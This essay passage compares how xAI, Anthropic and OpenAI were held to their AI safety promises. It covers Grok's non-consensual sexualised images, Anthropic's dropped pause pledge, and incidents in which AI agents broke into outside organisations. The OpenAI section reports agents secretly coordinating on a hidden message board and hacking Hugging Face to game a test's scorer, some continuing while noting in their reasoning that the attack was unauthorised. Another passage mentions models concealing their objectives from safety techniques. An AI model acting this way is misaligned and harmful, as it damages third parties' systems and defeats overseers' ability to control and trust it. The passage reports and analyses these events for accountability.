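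The American government's reaction was mixed. xAI lost a contract to supply Grok to staff of the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. But within days of its apology, xAI announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million, as part of a programme that also included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably been preparing the award before July 8, so they may still have taken the posts seriously, even though the posts did not stop the award.

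### Undressing people in photographs

The second episode began with an image-editing feature on X. Anyone on X could press a button to edit a picture, or tag Grok under somebody else's post and ask for a change, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. By late December 2025, many users were asking it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing without their consent. Some of the people in the pictures were children. Grok's separate app and website could produce far more explicit pictures, and since the summer xAI had offered a "Spicy" mode there for sexual content.

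*Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer-protection complaint that the City of Baltimore filed on March 24, gives the fullest public account of how many sexualised images Grok made. It cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million between December 29 and January 8, or roughly 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The New York Times conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of real people.

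The city blames much of the surge on Musk, who on December 31 shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and commented "Perfect". Grok made about 300,000 images on X in the nine days before his post and nearly 600,000 a day afterward. His example probably encouraged people, but the city overstates its case by placing all of the estimated 3 million images after his post, because the estimate covers eleven days that began two days before it. News coverage also spread word of the feature that week.

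xAI changed the tool in steps. On January 9 Grok's account began to tell users without a subscription that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Nolan (2026) reports that the limit followed widespread condemnation of the sexualised images. But the edit button on X and the separate app still worked for people who paid nothing, and a paying user could still undress a stranger.

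On January 14, xAI stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. DW also quotes a measure to "geoblock" the generation of such pictures on X in "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) says the company called the limit to subscribers an "extra layer of protection". The same day, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok.

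Reporters found later that month that the app and website still made the pictures. In March xAI restricted image generation there to subscribers too, but in June Wired was still finding sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok. The word "illegal" in the January statement also meant that xAI did not promise to refuse to generate such pictures where the law allowed them.

### Law, decency and other companies' habits

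The condemnation was at least as harsh as anything Google or OpenAI had faced, and hardly any of it concerned promises. French ministers called the images "manifestly illegal". British prime minister Keir Starmer called them "disgraceful", "disgusting" and unlawful. Indonesia's communications minister spoke of human rights and dignity, and California's attorney general found the reports "shocking". The July posts had drawn a similar response, including a Polish minister's warning about hate speech "driven by algorithms". Fortune, by contrast, had accused Google of betraying its users' trust and its own mission over pictures that broke no law.

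The lawyers for three victims whose photographs users had turned into child sexual abuse material applied another standard. Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026) says xAI refused to adopt "industry-standard" protections that every other major AI company used. On this argument, xAI owed people a safeguard, whether or not it had ever offered one, because its competitors had shown that such protection was practical.

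Baltimore's complaint comes closest to a charge of broken promises. Reuters' *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that the city's claim concerns the promotion of Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant. The City of Baltimore points out that X's rules declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and that the network's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that such exploitation could include computer-generated images. xAI's own usage policy had banned pornographic depictions of real people since January 2025. If the city proves its account of the images, X and xAI will struggle to reconcile them with these specific statements.

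The city is less persuasive when it argues that the phrase "maximal truth seeking" assured consumers of safeguards against abuse. A truthful model can still be unsafe, and Musk had presented truthfulness as an alternative to the usual restrictions. The city took the phrase from a Substack newsletter, and its source for the limits on Spicy mode is a website that may not belong to xAI. The city also had a legal reason to look for promises, since it accuses the companies of deception, as Florida accuses OpenAI. Its choice of words is therefore weak evidence of what had made people angry.

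### What the comparison can prove

These reactions show that when a model causes harm this serious, the harm is enough to explain the outrage, even if the developer made no prominent promise of safety. It is hard to believe that any of the ministers would have been milder if xAI had warned users that Grok might undress children.

The comparison cannot show whether a broken promise makes the outrage worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outrage is the sum of a score for harm and a score for a broken promise. If Google's pictures score 3 for harm and 2 for the promise, and Grok's score 8 for harm and 0 for the promise, xAI faces more outrage, 8 against 5, even though the promise raised the outrage at Google by two thirds. Any real comparison between the companies has the same problem.

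Musk is also more famous and politically divisive than Sundar Pichai, he joined in the trend himself, and xAI answered reporters with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies". Grok made its worst mistakes in public threads, where the victim and her acquaintances could see them, whereas ChatGPT made its worst mistakes in private. The choice of critics matters too, because ministers and attorneys general talk about the law as part of their job, while the commentators who attacked Gemini were discussing something the law barely covers. xAI did make promises in its usage policy, but it made few in its advertising, where most users would have looked.

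### Truth as a promise of its own

Musk's claim about truth gave critics a standard for judging xAI. In February 2025, users found that Grok 3's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted on his own initiative. United Nations University's *Grok 3's Brush with Censorship* said the episode had "cast a shadow on" the company's advertised ambition to build a truth-seeking model.

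Within a week of Grok 4's release that July, users showed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. When asked about the conflict in the Middle East, it wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". This may not have been deliberate, since a model that can identify its maker might treat the maker's opinion as relevant without being told to. The behaviour was legal and hurt nobody, but it was embarrassing, mainly because Musk had promised a model that followed the truth wherever it led.

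The same applies to Grok's flattery of Musk in November 2025, when it ranked him above the basketball player LeBron James for "holistic fitness". Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok, and this time most people laughed.

A more serious version of the complaint is that Grok's owner decides what counts as true. A New York Times analysis of thousands of Grok's answers supports it. The Times reported in September 2025 that xAI had moved the answers to the right on many issues, in several cases soon after Musk had objected to what Grok wrote. Before one change, Grok declined to say without more data whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and afterwards it blamed the left. Musk could reply that he was correcting a bias, since an early outside test had placed Grok on the left, and Grok 4 later did well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. But Grok's answers could be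 balanced on average and still depend on what its owner counts as true.

So a promise seems to matter most where the conduct would otherwise be acceptable. A model that looks up its owner's opinions would merely be odd if the owner had not advertised its independence, but fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl are wrong whatever the owner promised.

### xAI and the four conditions

xAI barely meets the condition that a power-holder stakes its authority on results. Musk boasts about Grok's abilities, but he has not offered its good behaviour as the reason why he should control it. He controls it because he owns it, and he alters it in public when he dislikes its answers.

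Outsiders could check Grok more easily than any of the models in the earlier cases because its posts and many of its instructions were public. But they could mainly check whether Grok had been hateful or indecent, and there is no agreed way to test for truth on contested political questions.

Demands on xAI rose, but not because of its own successes. The victims' lawyers cite safeguards that other companies had built, so a developer that promises little may still have to meet the standard that more ambitious competitors set. Zhao's argument does not account for this because it concerns one government and its own record.

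On the remaining condition, Musk has legal control through ownership, and he has supporters who share his values. On January 12, 2026, at the height of the scandal, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the military would put Grok on its networks and said that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke". He was judging Grok by what Musk had promised, and by that standard it had not failed. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for between five days and about three weeks, and authorities in Britain, the European Union, Canada and California opened investigations. For a short time, xAI lost more of its power to decide than Google did over Gemini, although xAI had staked less on good behaviour. Governments intervened because they thought the pictures were illegal or indecent, and they would have had the same grounds against a company that had promised nothing.

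## Anthropic and the promise to put safety first

Anthropic has probably staked more on its own good conduct than any other developer. Its founders left OpenAI out of concern for safety. They call the technology dangerous and ask the public to trust them with it because they expect to handle it more carefully than others would. This makes the company similar to the governments in Zhao's account that present their officials as moral examples.

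### Why the builders' character matters

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a full version of the claim on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

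If the odds depend on choices, as this argument holds, it matters a great deal whether a careful company or a reckless one builds the next model. Amodei therefore has to show that Anthropic chooses better than whoever would otherwise hold its place in the market.

Amodei's evidence is what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that competitors can adopt, and its reputation attracts recruits whom competitors also want. When someone joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes, and that the method works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up everyone else. Still, he writes, "in my view our track record validates the overall strategy".

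thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. If he is right, a company that draws others into racing for both safety and ability makes a poor bargain for the world. On the track record, he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes does not.

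Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best example of its safety commitments hurting the company. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A company that wanted only a reputation for principle could have found a less damaging way to get one. Anthropic nonetheless warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

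### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains, the policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and assign it an AI Safety Level. If its safeguards fell short of the level's requirements, Anthropic would hold the model back and pause the training of more capable ones. Other developers followed with similar frameworks, all voluntary.

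Anthropic had loosened a smaller commitment before it changed its promise to pause. In 2023 it promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, its policy described level 4 abilities in general terms but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had published a marked-up comparison showing the change, but its main version history did not mention it. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can weaken it without public scrutiny.

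Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy replaced it with published roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had made the change to avoid slowing its development. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

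Kaplan's reasoning follows from the founders' theory. If the risk depends on who builds the most advanced models, a careful company that stops while others continue lets less careful ones take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so his argument does not fully explain what had changed. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had hoped its example would lead to binding rules for everyone, and by 2026 no such rules existed.

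The new condition limits how long a pause can last. If its competitors keep working, Anthropic can stop for at most about as many months as it is ahead before it loses its lead, and for less if the lead must remain significant. In the November essay, Amodei put the usual gap between American developers at no more than a few months, and their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. The length of a pause now depends mainly on how far behind the competitors are, whereas under the old policy it depended on how long the safeguards took.

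Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what the promise was for. Nobody has shown that it trained a model when the old rule required it to pause, and it replaced the rule publicly. In that sense it changed the promise rather than broke it. Critics reply that the commitment to pause was what set Anthropic apart from other developers, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so if the company can withdraw the promise before then, it has committed to little more than announcing the change.

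The Chinese government also dropped a burdensome promise when it ended zero COVID, but by then many citizens wanted the policy gone. Anthropic dropped a promise that its most committed supporters valued. This spared the company a future burden but weakened the evidence for its good character.

### What Anthropic reported about its own models

The developers' reports of 2026 tested that character further. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three outside organisations, which the company declined to name. Its staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. According to Anadolu Agency, the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and the incidents dated back to April. Anthropic had meant to confine these cybersecurity tests to a closed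 environment but had set some up wrongly, so the models could reach real systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

Three organisations in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but it may make Anthropic's record look better than it is, since most runs may never have offered a way out. Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI said its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and it may have searched its records when it did because a competitor was in trouble. Even so, it published what it found, whereas Google disclosed similar incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

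The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" in July to "low" in September. Few companies publicly mark themselves down after a failure. But the ratings have no probabilities attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk grew by half or tenfold. Nolan reports that Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that happens, the public will learn less from each new rating of "low".

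The press and politicians mostly treated the incidents as an industry problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, presented the year's break-ins together as evidence that leading developers had failed to police themselves or design safe experiments. It gave Anthropic no visible credit for coming forward. Anthropic had warned investors that another company's accident could damage the whole industry, but here its own incidents helped to discredit other developers.

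### When failure confirms the warning

Some critics think a company that warns about AI can claim to be right whatever its models do. It can credit good behavior to its safeguards and cite bad behavior as evidence that AI is as dangerous as it said. The newsletter The State of AI argues that for five years existential risk was "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because it marked the company out as the responsible developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer who uses AI agents every day, compares the warnings to a song he has heard since 2019, in which only the stock-market ticker is new.

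Anthropic's warning is much like the promise of America as a land of opportunity, which is Zhao's example of a promise that failure cannot disprove. But Anthropic also claims to be careful, and an incident could weaken that claim.

A serious incident at Anthropic would support its warning that AI may be hard to control, but would also make it less likely that the company is unusually careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is hard to control and, independently, a 50 percent chance that Anthropic is unusually careful. If AI is hard to control, a careful company has a 40 percent chance of a serious incident in a year and a careless one has an 80 percent chance. If AI is easy to control, the chances are 10 and 20 percent. After an incident, the observer should raise the chance that AI is hard to control from 50 to 80 percent and lower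 the chance that Anthropic is careful from 50 to 33 percent.

The result changes if the observer learns only of incidents that companies choose to report. If a careful company finds and publishes nine incidents in ten and a careless one only three in ten, a published incident still raises the chance that AI is hard to control to 80 percent, but it also raises the chance that Anthropic is careful from 50 to 60 percent. The critics are right that a company that warns about AI can gain from its own failure, provided that the public would probably not have heard of it otherwise and that careless companies tend to stay silent. This gain shrinks as journalists and outside investigators find more incidents themselves.

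With the same numbers, a year without any published incident should lower the chance that AI is hard to control from 50 to about 43 percent. If an incident would raise that chance, a year without one must lower it. If someone counts each accident as proof of danger and each quiet year as proof of good safeguards, no event can weaken their claim, so no event can support it either. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he makes this promise in a parenthesis and does not say there what would change his mind.

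In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares, which meant it had more to lose by making its warnings. The State of AI points out that managers are legally liable for how they describe risks in a prospectus, which is written for people deciding whether to buy. This is a reason to think the warnings reflect what the managers believe, but a weaker one than it seems, because the law punishes companies more readily for leaving risks out than for including too many. CBS News quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that Anthropic was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that AI's abilities could outpace safety.

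### Who believed the September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit", but that this was no longer enough because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. He argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its competitors did.

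Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that four leading American developers endorsed a potential pause that weekend, and that critics soon expressed distrust of all of them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed such calls as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules that bind it for its own benefit. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

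Not every sceptic doubted Amodei's honesty. The investor Gavin Baker thought him sincere but said that the proposals would also be good for his business in the long run, and added, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." A sincere man can propose rules that suit his company, so evidence of his sincerity does not rebut the charge of self-interest. Endorsements from competitors do not rebut it either, since the other leading companies would also benefit from rules that kept the current leaders in place. The law Amodei later proposed is a better defence, because it would cover only companies at the frontier and spare smaller ones, though a company about to reach the frontier would still have reason to complain.

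Critics from the other side thought he was warning about the wrong things. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushed aside dangers that already exist, such as AI in weapons that are killing people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

Jacob Coxon's resignation hurt Anthropic in a different way, because he had believed in the company. He joined in 2026 for its safety reputation and quit in September, calling for a pause in AI development. According to The State of AI, he told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. If he is right, good intentions are not enough to make a company keep its promises under competition. Anthropic implied roughly the same when it dropped its promise to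 pause.

### The draft bill and the case for accountability

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks high expectations of Anthropic are useful. He wants more employees, journalists and experts to hold AI companies to account, and he thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. It works, he argues, because many people inside the companies want to do right, and because the companies fear losing staff who conclude that they work for "the bad guys". A company that recruits on its virtue is more exposed to this pressure than one that recruits on salary alone. On this view, promises exist so that people can hold Anthropic to them, and the word "trap" makes ordinary accountability sound like a misfortune.

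Wiblin used the leverage himself after the leak of a draft federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. By his account, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, explain how and when the harm could happen, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator, and each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again. Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would qualify.

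The draft would also have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation, which would have undone most of the leading state laws. It listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those states would lose. However, Wiblin noticed that the leaked text did not connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written, states would have kept that power. He assumed that Anthropic meant to connect them.

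He objected that Anthropic would mostly decide for itself when to stop. He also gave the best argument for the draft, which was that parts of the Trump administration were hostile to Anthropic and might use broad discretion to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. The company therefore had reason not to want the executive to have that discretion. He proposed letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

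Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic said that it would rewrite the clauses on state law, but Wiblin understood the changes as letting states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but not halt a model themselves. Amodei's November essay would give government considerably more power to stop a model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI"), he wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he wants regulators to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

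This episode supports the accountability view better than the trap. Critics compared a private document with a public character, complained, and got at least part of what they asked for. The episode also shows a limit, since the critics could object only because someone had leaked the text.

### A six-week delay and other people's eyes

The November essay announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) against theft and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues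 in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI notes that he presents his company's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is sensible given the history of the pause, because Anthropic can end an experiment without breaking its word, but it also gives the public less to hold the company to.

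Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders also can't easily check the 14-day rule, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research.

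The same critic gives a reason to believe that some delay did occur. He reports that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a model by more than a month. This is the best outside evidence for the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Securities law gives the disclosure force, much as deception law did for the privacy policies of the 1990s. The critic adds that Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk before it listed its shares and as safety leadership afterwards.

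The delay does not seem to have hurt the company much with investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. It is unclear how much of the rise the essay caused, because an index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the stock. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where competitors are months apart.

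An estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helps in judging that. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, and a few weeks before the essay they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even a year with six weeks of work lost would bring about 1.8 times the previous year's progress, and Anthropic will lose less than six weeks because only pretraining waits. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. In his view, that is longer than any one company could delay without losing its lead.

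METR's estimate is also a small success for outside access, since a company anxious to look cautious would probably not have publicised it. Embedded evaluators are meant to have such access continuously. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House accord of September recommended similar steps to other companies. This may not resolve doubts about safety claims, according to Olson's report, because METR is one of the evaluators Anthropic has suggested and sceptics point to financial and personal ties between the two. Many such organisations employ former staff of the leading developers, use their models for free and take money from funders concerned with existential risk.

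Even a fully independent evaluator would not give Anthropic procedural legitimacy in Zhao's sense, because an evaluator reports on decisions but does not select the people who make them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), while a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, but the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them.

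Mandatory testing would come closer. Amodei proposes that government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, with the power to stop a release. He compares this to the regulation of aviation and medicines. Developers would still choose their own leaders, but an elected legislature would set their limits. A dangerous model would fail an inspection, much as a faulty car is recalled, and people could blame the model or the inspector without questioning who should build AI. At present the main federal testing agency evaluates only models that developers submit voluntarily, and Trump has shown little interest in doing more.

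### Anthropic and the four conditions

Anthropic meets the first condition more fully than Google, OpenAI or xAI. Amodei cites the company's track record as proof that its strategy is right, and Anthropic uses that strategy to justify building dangerous technology at all. A bad record would therefore weaken the argument for the company's existence as well as hurt its sales.

The public can check only some of Anthropic's promises. Anyone could compare the 2023 policy with the 2026 one, but outsiders can see little of the six-week delay. No event could settle whether the world is safer because Anthropic exists, since nobody can observe a world without it.

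Evidence that success raises demands is mixed. The Race to the Top is supposed to raise the standard people expect of developers, and Lifland responded to a voluntary delay by asking for a far longer one. But his group already wanted the longer delay, so Anthropic's action did not prompt the demand. Wiblin comes closer to showing the effect when he judges the draft bill more harshly because Anthropic markets itself as the responsible company. But such demands rise with what a company says about itself, whether or not it has succeeded.

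On the fourth condition, the complaints about Anthropic differ from most of those in the earlier cases because Baker and Wiblin object to who decides, not only to what was decided. Baker does not want a few people to control intelligence, and Wiblin does not want "a handful of people at one AI company" and two officials to decide whether to take the risk. Zhao feared this kind of objection in China and did not find it in India. Amodei partly agrees with Baker and Wiblin. He says that self-regulation is not enough and asks for a law that would take some decisions away from him, although the draft his company circulated privately would have made the most important one very hard to take away.

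## OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. OpenAI kept a looser pledge and had to act on it within six months. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. It had admitted more than any developer before it and begun to promise less about its models, which might seem a way out of Zhao's trap.

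### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI committed in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to rate its models' dangerous abilities, including hacking, from low to critical. It would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced the limit on release with a judgement. OpenAI could release a model rated High once it judged that safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model that reached that level until it had specified safeguards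 that met a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards takes less time than building them, though OpenAI also said it would need adequate safeguards while developing such a model.

An internal advisory group makes recommendations under this framework, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague", because it requires the risk to be sufficiently minimised, which anyone would ask for at any level of danger.

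The 2025 framework also correctly warned that a model able to hack well and get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. For models rated High in cybersecurity, it therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI first gave a model that rating in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, promptly accused the company of failing to keep its safety commitments. By May, when OpenAI (2026) published a further document explaining how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union, its promises about process were no longer purely voluntary.

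### The attack and who disclosed it

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI resumed testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. It used weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

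Impossible tasks seem to have started the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and many kept attacking after they had the answer because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised but carried on anyway, while a few refused to take part.

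Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also gone to the police. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

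OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened, but disclosed it quickly once it did. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team's repair incidentally wiped the board, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the other team had seen. OpenAI first described the board publicly at a security conference on August 5. On August 26, three months after the early signals appeared, it admitted missing them in a report that Fortune (2026) puts at 37 pages.

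The scale of the attack emerged just as slowly. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the new figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends the companies' changing accounts, arguing that a dated correction is a sign of honest reporting and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently. That seems right, but no correction could have given Hugging Face the warning that OpenAI was in a position to act on in May.

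The outside investigation cannot settle how badly OpenAI handled that warning. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment and read over a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI asked them to look at July 7 to 13, excluded its own investigation and remedies from the review, and could remove any non-public information from what they published. They say their report notes any important removals. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May, and why nobody stopped the tests, comes from OpenAI.

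### The failure and the delay

OpenAI admitted that the models' behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be" and that the incident "should never have occurred". It also maintained that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. In a test it built afterwards, the standard ChatGPT setup could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

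That last figure deserves less weight because OpenAI had since improved the monitoring using what it learned from the attack. The defence also counts against OpenAI, because if it had safeguards that would have worked, it had left them off. OpenAI broke a process pledge if a test involving tens of thousands of agents counts as a "large-scale internal deployment". If it doesn't, the pledge did not cover the situation to which the 2025 warning most applied.

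Early reporting focused on the technology. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the attack the latest sign that capable models can be dangerous even in tests meant for defence. By late August the focus had moved to OpenAI's conduct, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signals the company had "missed and failed to act on". Two articles are thin evidence of a general shift, but the shift makes sense, because a model's escape can look like a surprise until it emerges that people ignored warnings.

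The delay mattered in Australia too, where OpenAI notified the government only months after its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. However little the agents did there, the late notice was a grievance because a government cannot limit the damage from an intrusion it has not heard about. Not every complaint was about lateness, though. The Associated Press report that faulted the developers' self-policing in September cited what their agents had done. The attack therefore raised doubts about whether developers can control their models, and the missed and late warnings made it less clear that they can be trusted to report when they cannot.

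### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI changed its promises several times between August and December. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

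OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for models meant for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run and would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, an expense that a company interested only in appearances could have avoided. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman told a newsletter the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

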